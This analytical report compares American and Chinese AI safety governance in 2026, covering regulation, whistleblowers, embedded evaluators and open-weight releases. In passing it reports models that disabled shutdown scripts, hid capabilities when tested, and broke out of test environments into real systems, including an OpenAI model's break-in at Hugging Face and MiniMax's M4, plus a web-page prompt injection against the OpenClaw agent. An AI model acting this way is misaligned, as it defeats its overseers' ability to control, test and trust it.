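An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework under which the government would get access to top models up to 30 days before release. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department, citing national security, used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, including Fable 5, which the company had released to the public only days earlier. The models returned on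 1 July. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

The voluntary review can work much like a licence, as Lawfare's title suggests. The imaginary company would be unwise to skip it after seeing the government take a competitor's best models off the market for 19 days. The company would also know less about the review than its counterpart in Hangzhou knows about the Chinese content test. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework.

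The table shows which of these measures bind the company in December 2026.

| Measure | What it involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI measures | assessment, filing, removal of illegal content | in force since August 2023 |
| GB 45438-2025 | labels on AI-generated content | in force since September 2025, mandatory |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | content and training-data tests | in force since November 2025, recommended but used for filing |
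| China's companion-chatbot rules | protection of minors and users in danger | in force since 15 July 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | published framework, launch reports, incident reports | in force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | similar duties, faster incident reports | takes effect in January 2027 |
| Federal access before release | government review of top models | voluntary |
| Federal export controls | power to restrict access to a model | in force, used against Anthropic in June 2026 |

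### The compliance hypothesis

These rules may explain why Chinese developers publish so little about safety. The developers report to a regulator that can block their products, and they gain little by showing the same results to anyone else. American developers had no such regulator for years, so they tried to win trust with public promises. If this explanation is right, Chinese companies should do roughly what their regulators ask and little more, and companies in both countries should change their behaviour when the law changes.

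Accounts from people who attended the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 support the first prediction. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a collection from the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, says that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation and that few treat it as a research priority of their own. Developers follow the government's rules and already find them burdensome. Contacts close to the regulators said that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information, and that loss of control of AI was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities.

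This evidence is useful because it comes from conversations with people in the industry, but the contacts are unnamed, so readers can't tell which companies they know. Some were also promoting a position. Several argued that American chip restrictions harm safety because laboratories short of computing power cut corners, which may be true but is also an argument for selling those laboratories chips.

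The Future of Life Institute's reviewers attributed the Chinese companies' ratings largely to regulation, and also criticised the companies for leaving long-term dangers to the government. One criticism was that this amounted to "complete passivity" on highly advanced AI.

Companies also seem to respond when the law changes. As American and European deadlines approached, all five American developers in the AI Safety Index published fuller safety frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute. Some of the new text closely follows the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has sections on "systemic risk", the European Union's term, and "critical safety incidents", California's term. It also has risk tiers for manipulation and loss of control, which are not among the three dangers tracked in the company's Preparedness Framework. METR (2025) published a framework text that marks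 which passages derive from SB 53. But the law seems to have changed what companies write more than it has limited their freedom, since the institute found that the fuller frameworks still sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits and clear rules on who decides.

The hypothesis does not easily explain why companies under the same law, such as Anthropic and xAI, behave differently. Mistral came last in the Index although the European Union has some of the world's most extensive AI legislation. That legislation covers companies that sell models in Europe wherever they are based, so it applies to the developers in both first and last place.

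Mistral's result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026 and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers only in August, as The Next Web reported. Mistral may have been waiting until it had to comply. If so, the law was not enough to change its behaviour before fines were possible, and Anthropic must have had other reasons to publish as much as it did.

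Law doesn't fully explain recent disclosures by Chinese companies either. No Chinese rule required MiniMax to describe how M4 escaped its test environment, or DeepSeek to publish a policy on frontier risk. DeepSeek may still have been responding to law. Its policy puts an ethics committee in charge of releases, and in April 2026, according to Concordia AI, the industry ministry and nine other bodies issued measures requiring companies to set up AI ethics committees that review projects before they proceed. The four risks in DeepSeek's policy are also the four in the EU's code of practice. DeepSeek may have had European regulators in mind, or it may have taken the list from the Shanghai framework on which it based its red lines.

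The hypothesis plausibly explains which dangers Chinese developers concentrate on, but it explains less well their silence on weapons and hacking, which filing doesn't cover. Reporting to a government also doesn't prevent a company from publishing. OpenAI and Anthropic both share models with government testers and still release long system cards.

### How far Chinese rules reach frontier risk

None of the 31 risks in the content standard is about hacking ability, weapons or loss of control. Some questions might touch on these subjects, since the list includes promoting terrorism and endangering people's health. But a company can pass without measuring whether its model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network. The standard's rules on cyberattacks mostly protect the model itself, for example by requiring the company to look for hidden backdoors.

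Chinese officials and their advisers have written far more about frontier risk in guidance. The main documents come from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, which also oversaw the content standard. The committee has issued an AI Safety Governance Framework every year since 2024 under the CAC's guidance. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* presents these updates as a way for the CAC to keep its influence without rushing out new binding rules.

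In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Carnegie Endowment researchers Sheehan and Singer (2025) found that version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework showed growing concern about the abuse of open models and loss of control. The new version also included a scheme for grading risks, which regulators in each sector were supposed to adapt. The framework was not binding, but Sheehan and Singer thought it could preview technical standards and possibly regulations.

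TC260 presented its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026 at the opening of China's national cybersecurity week, as Xinhua reported in *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework calls for research into common rules for catastrophic AI risks and for timely measures against threats to human survival. It warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement and that people may not be able to predict or control where this leads.

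The framework describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, models that recognised a test and hid what they could do, and models that broke out of a test environment and into real systems to get a better score. It gives no names, but OpenAI's July incident fits the last description. It warns that users can remove the safeguards from open models and that developers can't repair every copy. It also criticises closed models, because outsiders have difficulty auditing safeguards that the developer designed alone.

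In 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng of China University of Political Science and Law explains that the framework is not legally binding, but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. He also expects companies that follow it to win more trust from users. A company that needs the CAC's consent for its next launch probably cares more about avoiding the regulator's displeasure than about winning that trust.

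Guidance can also become a national standard. TC260 published a technical document on content security in February 2024, and the national standard based on it took effect 21 months later. A frontier-risk standard that followed version 3.0 at the same pace would take effect in mid-2028. Standards for AI agents may come sooner. TC260 has proposed eight and wants to prioritise six of them over the next year or two, according to Concordia AI.

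Other documents suggest less urgency. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that guidelines on emergency response mention frontier risks only briefly. *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term. The think tank also tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. Official interest may be growing. In September 2026, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI with biology as risks.

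China's parliament could pass a general AI law, and AI legislation was on the work plans for both 2025 and 2026, but Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* found no official draft. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law directs the state to support AI innovation and strengthen risk prevention, but it doesn't give companies detailed duties.

Three groups of legal scholars have drafted their own AI laws for China. The earliest, from a group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, would require developers of foundation models to get a yearly report from an independent body made up mainly of outsiders, as DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China’s Artificial Intelligence Law* explains. The draft would also require human control over AI that operates autonomously. Zhang and Yang's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China* sets out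 when developers, providers and users would be liable for misuse. The most recent draft, from Nanjing University in April 2026, is only 13 pages long and leaves most details to later regulations.

The first draft would go further than SB 53 in one respect, because its yearly report would come from people outside the company. But none of the three has official standing. In April 2026, two articles in state media argued against a comprehensive law, saying it would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology.

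### Censorship and the machinery of testing

Critics object that Chinese safety standards are largely a system of censorship, and they can cite much in the content standard as evidence. Its first group of risks includes harming the national image, and the refusal tests reward a model that can discuss China's political system without offending the state. A company's safety staff may spend much of their time meeting these requirements. Graylin and colleagues also report a worry that cooperating with China on "safety" could legitimise speech controls that the United States opposes.

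The criticism fairly describes the standard's priorities but not its full contents. Only eight of the 31 risks are in the group on socialist values, and some of those, such as terrorism and violence, would also concern an American company. Much of the rest deals with discrimination, privacy and copyright. China's companion-chatbot rules show that its regulators also act against harms with little connection to politics.

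Defenders can reply that the same process could include other tests. The CAC already makes companies assess a chatbot before launch, meet numerical pass marks and report the results. The standard also requires a new assessment after major updates. If TC260 added tests for hacking or biological weapons, companies would have to take them seriously. No American state has an equivalent procedure, and the federal one is officially voluntary.

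The new tests would be harder to run, however, because measuring hacking ability takes specialists and a lot of computing power. Shanghai AI Laboratory has much of this expertise. Paul Triolo, one of Graylin's co-authors, found little public evidence that the laboratory can legally demand access to companies' models before release, or that its findings automatically affect regulatory approval. The laboratory also develops its own models, so it would be testing its competitors' models.

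Regulators might hesitate to add the burden. Kristy Loke, another contributor to the collection, writes that the State Council paired the 2023 measures with a message to regulators to regulate lightly and avoid deterring innovation.

The filing requirement also misses some frontier risks because it applies only when a company offers a service to the Chinese public. A developer could train a dangerous model and use it internally for months without filing, or publish a model's weights for the rest of the world without offering a chatbot in China. To cover these cases, regulators would have to require tests during training and before any release of weights, tests that DeepSeek has promised to run voluntarily.

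## Who can criticise an AI developer in public, and does it change anything?

Regulators can act only on what they know, and most of the evidence about a dangerous model stays inside the company that built it. *AI末日论吵翻美国，中国为何静悄悄？* (Chen, 2026), published on the business site Huxiu in September 2026, quotes the financial researcher Li Yong, who argues that American regulators need whistleblowers, reporters, outside testers and courts to learn what companies won't volunteer. China has fewer people who can publicly reveal such information.

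| Critic | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Current staff | Can complain internally, talk to reporters or post openly, but may lose their jobs | Can complain internally or to an authority; public criticism is rare and usually anonymous |
| Former staff | Can speak unless an exit agreement forbids it; the company may take them to arbitration | Face similar contracts, and platforms may delete their posts |
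| Journalists | Can publish leaks with strong legal protection, but may lose access to the company | Can cover products and business; censors can order articles removed |
| Campaign groups | Can publish rankings, lobby and support lawsuits; may face legal demands for their records | Few independent groups exist |
| Academics | Can name companies and testify to Congress; some depend on company money | Can warn about the technology and propose laws; seldom accuse a Chinese company by name |
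| Users and courts | Can sue for large sums, slowly and at great expense | Can complain to the provider or regulator, or sue, usually for small sums |
| Outside evaluators | Can work inside some companies, which limit what they publish | Can test models for companies or the state; state testers mostly leave out names |

### Staff who speak, and what it costs them

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, and those who signed could not reveal that the agreement existed. The news site Vox reported the terms, and within about a week OpenAI told former staff it would not enforce them. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares. The company later published its policy on raising concerns.

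This is the clearest case of criticism changing what a developer did, because the company gave former staff a written release. It was also a small concession, since it didn't delay any model.

In 2025 Meta enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who had published a memoir about the company, and an arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book. The order did not bind her publisher, and the book became a bestseller. The memoir was mostly about Facebook, but a Meta researcher worried about an AI model would have noticed what happened to her. The Future of Life Institute, probably with this case in mind, reported that Meta's whistleblowing policy looked reasonable but that "active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement" undermined it.

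OpenAI's own staff have a more recent reason to be careful. On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The three denied this a week later in an open letter to the company's safety committees, according to *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) by Bot Mutiny, a small site that collected the press reports. The researchers wrote that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they had before. The next day OpenAI accused the three of a "significant breach of trust" and said it had not fired them for raising safety concerns.

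*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the researchers had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. That makes the dismissals look worse, but it doesn't show that OpenAI was punishing them for what they found, because people who worked on the investigation would also have had sensitive information to leak. Outsiders can't judge between the two accounts without the evidence, which is confidential.

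Whichever account is true, safety researchers still at OpenAI now have to guess which of their routine conversations with colleagues at other organisations could end their careers. Blame-free reporting is meant to prevent that kind of fear.

### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. In seven posts on X, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed what was at stake. He wrote that people at Anthropic understood the danger but believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they felt they had to build superintelligence first.

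Coxon's posts are evidence about attitudes inside the companies, from someone who had worked at both, but he published no documents and described no hidden incident. Anthropic's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. This reply makes the posts harder to dismiss. Hubinger wrote it under his own name, so he evidently didn't expect to be fired for it.

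The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Fortune. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. In *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), the blogger paddo quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as agreeing with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

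On 12 September, four days after the resignation, Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators lasting access, similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

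Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately, whatever its competitors did.

Coxon can't take much credit for the content of this plan. Amodei wrote that two things had convinced him: AI's growing role in building its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face. He had also supported the general idea before Coxon resigned. In July he was one of 1,171 employees of leading AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to help develop ways to slow automated AI research. Coxon's posts may have affected when Amodei published and how many people paid attention.

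The July statement was a much safer kind of criticism. It accused no company, and the signatories included senior executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, so junior researchers took little risk by signing. But it put on record that people throughout the industry feared they might be unable to control what they were building.

### The pressure of November 2026

In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen anonymous sources familiar with debates at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some people wanted to keep such models inside the companies, while others wanted to stop training new ones. Employees also feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

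Anonymity let these people describe disagreements that neither company would have announced. It also means readers cannot tell how many of them still worked there, or how common their views were among the companies' thousands of employees.

Six days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company would also wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones. Mills's article can't have prompted the whole decision, because an Anthropic spokesperson had already mentioned delays to pretraining in it. Amodei called the delay proactive and said no security incident had prompted it. Staff may still have influenced him, since people usually argue with their managers for some time before they contact a reporter.

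### Whistleblowing policies and their limits

Of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 Index, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published their whistleblowing policies. Three of the four indicators in the index's governance domain concern whistleblowing: whether the policy is public, how good it is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. Anthropic earned a B in that domain, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and Alibaba a D-. Z.ai, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral failed. The institute advised the three Chinese companies, Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek, to set up a whistleblowing policy and publicise it.

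Employees can read a published policy before they decide whether to speak, and outsiders can compare it with what the company does next. But the policy is still only a promise, and OpenAI had published its own well before it fired the three researchers.

California's SB 53 adds some legal protection for staff whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. Since January 2026, frontier developers may not punish them for telling the authorities, or managers able to act, about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. The largest developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. These protections might not cover a pretraining researcher like Coxon, and the law's list of protected recipients leaves out journalists and nonprofit safety organisations.

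The Chinese government supports whistleblowing in principle. In 2019 the State Council called for rewarding and strictly protecting insiders who report serious violations or major hidden dangers. A Chinese engineer who reports a problem this way might get a quicker result than an American who posts on X, because China's internet regulator can suspend a service. However, the public may never learn of the problem.

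### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026, the outside evaluator METR began working inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares such evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place in banks. METR publishes its own conclusions. Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto a report. The company wants evaluators who own none of its shares and don't depend on it for money.

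In November, METR published an assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

Readers know this because METR had negotiated the right to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Without that right, the report would have looked complete. Readers can tell roughly how much they have to take on trust, but they must still rely on METR's reading of evidence they can't see. METR acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

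OpenAI followed in November with embedded assessments by four organisations, listed in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They may say publicly what limited their work. Transluce has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception and manipulation, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

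In September, responding to Anthropic's pledge, Altman said OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-level access. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the resulting pilot as much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot because nobody had forced OpenAI to act, but noted that the company's announcement left out Altman's pledge.

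An evaluator who works for six weeks within an agreed scope can test a particular claim. One with lasting access is more likely to notice that a company has changed its rules shortly before a launch or stopped running an awkward test. In both arrangements, the company decides whether to invite the evaluators back, so they have a reason to stay on good terms with it even if they own no shares.

Chinese companies have begun to publish outside assessments too, although Concordia AI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro covered only one model, not the company's training or internal decisions. The state-backed institute CAICT added deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark in February 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Its first results that year covered only AI agents running on users' devices. CAICT mostly publishes anonymous results, so its work rarely exposes a particular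 company to criticism.

### Campaigners and courts in the United States

American campaign groups can criticise a developer without access to its offices, but the developer may respond through the courts. In 2025, during its legal fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI sent subpoenas to several nonprofits that had criticised it. One was Encode, whose founder, Sneha Revanur, later helped grade the companies in the 2026 Index. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind the groups, while Encode saw the subpoena as an attempt at intimidation. Encode had campaigned for SB 53, which became law despite the dispute. Such a dispute is easily affordable for a large company but can take up much of a small charity's time and money.

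Lawsuits against developers can produce quick changes to products. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, and about five weeks later the company introduced parental controls for ChatGPT. OpenAI may already have been working on them, but the lawsuit gave it a strong reason to finish. Lawsuits are less useful against frontier risks, because someone must usually have been harmed before a case can be brought.

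### Criticism in China

Reporters Without Borders ranked China 178th and the United States 57th of 180 countries for press freedom in 2025. Chinese rules reserve original political reporting for licensed, state-controlled organisations, and censors can have articles and posts deleted. Business and technology sites have more freedom. Huxiu, for example, published Chen's judgment that China has many rules for AI but outsiders have difficulty verifying what companies do about them.

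Chen also found few departures like Coxon's in China, and few technical teams that voluntarily describe the serious harm their own models could cause. One likely reason is that engineers fear their employer or the censors. Another is that they may have less to warn about, because Chinese models are less capable. Li thinks the industry concentrates on present problems, such as unlawful content and data protection, partly because it is still catching up.

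Employees of Chinese developers sometimes criticise them anonymously. In July 2025 an unnamed group published an analysis claiming that one of Huawei's Pangu models closely resembled Alibaba's Qwen, and Huawei's AI laboratory denied basing it on another company's model. Someone who claimed to work on the Pangu team then posted a statement on GitHub, an American site for sharing software, accusing colleagues of passing off other companies' models as their own. Outsiders could not confirm who the author was or settle the dispute. The complaint was about honesty and credit, not danger, but an engineer could reveal a suppressed safety test in the same way.

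Chinese academics have some freedom to discuss extreme risks in public, even though company staff stay silent. Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. He also helped grade the 2026 Index, in which DeepSeek failed overall, though his grades are confidential. According to Concordia AI, two groups of Chinese legal scholars wrote about catastrophic loss of control in early 2026. They made proposals for future legislation, which is safer than accusing a company.

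The most prominent Chinese criticism of an AI product in 2026 came from the state. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent created by an Austrian programmer, spread quickly in China early in the year. In February the industry ministry warned, through its vulnerability database, of security risks in some versions. In March the national cybersecurity emergency team explained how hidden instructions on a web page could make the agent leak data. The Ministry of State Security then published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", in which it warned that OpenClaw could help spread misinformation.

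WeChat users forwarded a *People's Daily* report on the emergency team's warning more than 100,000 times. Officials then wrote separate advice for users, companies, cloud providers and developers, the standards committee TC260 drafted a guide to safe use, and an industry alliance tested cloud platforms. Official criticism in China can reach a huge audience and lead to action within weeks. But officials choose the target, which in this case was foreign software, although Chinese cloud companies had to respond.

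Ordinary users have some power as well. China's generative AI rules require providers to offer a complaints channel, and users can report violations to the authorities. Users and businesses can also go to court. In 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered an AI company to pay 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) after its service generated pictures of the Japanese superhero Ultraman. The court also faulted the company for failing to provide a complaints channel, warn users of risks or label its output.

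In another case, a chatbot gave a user false information about a university and then promised him 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. He sued, but the Hangzhou Internet Court ruled that the promise did not bind the company and that the company had taken reasonable care. These cases clarify what providers owe the public in everyday use, but they reveal little about weapons, hacking or loss of control.

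### Why a clean record proves little

The scarcity of Chinese equivalents to the American cases does not show that Chinese developers have fewer problems, because incidents at some companies may be less likely to become public. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an American company has 10 serious incidents in a year, each with a 50% chance of becoming public. On average, the public hears about five. A Chinese company has 40 incidents, each with only a 2% chance of becoming public. If the chances are independent, the probability that the public hears about none of them is 0.98^40, or about 45%.

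The real chances of an incident are unknown, and Chinese companies may well have fewer incidents. But a clean record is reassuring only if staff, reporters or evaluators would probably have exposed a problem. The Future of Life Institute took this view when it criticised Z.ai for having no whistleblowing channel, even though Z.ai had no reported incidents. MiniMax's disclosure in December 2026 that M4 had escaped its test environment worsened the company's public record without making its safety practices any worse.

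### Better safety or better publicity?

Chen warns that disclosure can become a "safety performance", in which a company signs pledges and joins alliances but doesn't reveal all its incidents or give its safety team the power to stop a launch. Karpf (2026) made a related objection to Amodei's essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and arguing that the industry should not be trusted to regulate itself. On this view, public criticism mostly leads companies to express more concern about risk.

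Some responses are hard to dismiss as publicity because they require a sacrifice from the company and outsiders can check them. OpenAI gave up a legal means of acting against its former staff. Anthropic let METR see confidential evidence and tell the public that most of the best evidence was missing. Amodei's call for a slower pace required no sacrifice until the company delayed a training run, and it is unclear how much criticism contributed to that delay.

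Open criticism has therefore most clearly changed who may speak and what outsiders may see. Both changes should make it harder for a company to ignore a danger its staff have noticed. There is much less evidence that criticism has stopped a company from training or releasing a particular model.

Companies also differ in how they respond to public pressure. xAI faces the same journalists, courts and campaigners as Anthropic, and Grok's sexualised images of real people caused a public scandal. Yet xAI fell from fourth to seventh place in the 2026 Index, and the institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

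Recent changes in China suggest that a company can improve its safety practices without much open criticism at home. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Tencent published an 81-page system card for its Hy4 model, including independent tests for frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company. Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Z.ai carried out security reviews before releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 in stages. Thorbecke attributes the shift to growing pressure within China and to the debate abroad. If she is right, Chinese developers are responding partly to criticism that Americans can publish more freely than people in China can, and Chinese users benefit from it.

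## How do business models and reputation affect safety practice?

A developer that sells access to a closed model can monitor its customers, ban those who abuse the service and tighten the safeguards at any time. If it publishes the weights instead, it loses most of that control over the copies and has to find other ways to earn money from them. Many leading Chinese developers publish their weights anyway, mostly for commercial reasons.

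### Why Chinese developers publish weights

Li Zixuan, who directs product strategy at Z.ai, has explained why the company opened its flagship model, which was still closed in 2024. After DeepSeek released its open R1 model, Z.ai's leaders realised that giving a model away could make them famous, and that paid access and partnerships could bring in money afterwards, according to Cheung and Wang's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (2026). Li also said that a Chinese company had to be open to enter the American market, because customers there would not accept a connection to its servers. They can run an open model on their own computers without sending data to China.

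Graylin and colleagues found that people in China pay for generated video, but that chatbots and other text services earn little there. Foreign users therefore matter to Chinese laboratories, which earn a growing share of their revenue abroad.

Publishing weights also helps a company that is short of computing power. Scientific American reported that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. It published the weights later that month, which let other companies host the model for customers Moonshot could not serve.

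The Chinese government has its own reasons to encourage the release of open weights. In July 2026, 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, through which China offers developing countries access to AI. Cheung and Wang compare it to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, a multilateral lender that China created more than a decade ago, except that the new organisation mainly offers access to models instead of finance. Open weights are also useful to the state at home. Ministries, banks and the armed forces can run an open model offline on classified data, and no supplier can cut them off. Chinese chipmakers can also adapt their products to a model when they have its weights.

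State encouragement can't fully explain why Chinese developers release models openly, because some large companies have held models back. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. In January 2026, Chinese media reported a dispute at Alibaba between engineers who wanted to release everything and managers who cared more about revenue from paid access. Laboratory heads told Graylin that Alibaba's more closed approach to certain models was a business decision.

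That business decision may become more common. The average price of output from Chinese models rose from about 12 yuan per million tokens (words or parts of words) in early 2025 to about 22 yuan in the second quarter of 2026, according to *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全* (吕, 2026). The more a company can charge for access, the more it loses by letting others host the same model.

### What openness does to safety

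After releasing an open model, a developer cannot recall it or apply its own filters to copies that other companies host. Those companies also compete with one another, and a host that runs no filters saves computing power and annoys fewer customers with refusals. The developer can influence such a host only through the licence.

Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 requires any organisation with annual revenue above $10 billion to go through a security review before offering the model as a service, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). Smaller hosts are exempt, although they are probably less likely to have their own safety staff. The rule applies mainly to big cloud companies, which are also the competitors that could take the most business from Z.ai.

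Openness also has safety benefits. After OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff first tried to investigate with commercial American models. Safeguards led these models to refuse to analyse some of the malicious code, so the staff used an open Chinese model instead, according to Hall (2026), in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*.

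Outside researchers have a similar problem. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at the University of Cambridge, told Hall that some companies give special access to people who study defence, but academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. They don't need permission to study an open model. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that restricting American developers would keep capable models from criminals, since developers in other countries will publish them anyway. He also dislikes the alternative, in which a few companies control the most powerful systems.

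An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang there was less reason to worry, because few people have the computers to run the largest models at a scale that would threaten China's security, and the United States, which does, already has better models. This is true of an attack that needs thousands of copies of a model. But GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes (Cornelißen 2026, *GLM-5.3*). That is too much for an ordinary home computer, though a well-funded criminal group could rent the hardware. The engineer was also thinking about China's security, and a hospital elsewhere is much easier to attack than the Chinese state.

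How much defenders benefit depends partly on how far open models lag behind closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open models were four to seven months behind in hacking, according to Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Defenders with early access to the closed models can use those months to find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally good tool without safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes releasing models in tiers, with open weights only where there is credible evidence that the risks can be managed. Several Chinese developers began doing something similar in 2026.

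### Staged and restricted releases in 2026

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 as a hosted service on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights because, it said, the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. It published the weights on 28 August, after two extra weeks of safety assessment.

Z.ai's model card shows why the company was worried. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can understand a real flaw and prove that it is exploitable, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws, GLM-5.3 slightly outscored the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in Z.ai's comparison, though it remained behind them at exploitation. Z.ai and more than ten security teams also used its models to examine real software and found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity. They began reporting the flaws to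 China's national vulnerability databases.

A two-week head start leaves little time to repair thousands of flaws and is much shorter than the gap the British institute measured. But the delay put Z.ai at some disadvantage in a market where, according to 吕, new models appear almost weekly.

Moonshot removed hacking-related material from the data and training exercises for Kimi K3.1 Pro while keeping general programming. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, according to the Reuters story *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). Moonshot had published the weights by 5 November, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported.

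The restricted model still did better on the test than Kimi K3, which anyone could already download. Moonshot said it did not want to advance the "absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights. If that frontier includes closed American models, Moonshot could release the best open hacking model and still keep its word. DeepSeek's rules for releasing weights, published six weeks later, allow similar leeway.

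In October, ByteDance's research unit, Seed, created an Alignment & Preparedness team and advertised for ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. It promised them computing capacity comparable to that of the teams building frontier models, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). The Chinese newspaper *The Paper* described Seed as the first frontier laboratory in China with a separate safety and alignment department. Ten researchers are few for a company of ByteDance's size. The promise of computing capacity will be hard for outsiders to check, though the recruits will be able to tell if it isn't kept.

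### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would ban exports of models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Reuters reported that the draft would also ban exports of technology for generating malicious software with AI and restrict AI tools that search for security flaws.

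The draft export controls leave most of the open-weight business alone. They exempt technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, and promise simpler licensing for other open-source exports. They also do not cover access through websites, apps and connections to a company's servers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Concordia AI summed up the controls as "not the end of open weight". Public consultation closed on 15 November.

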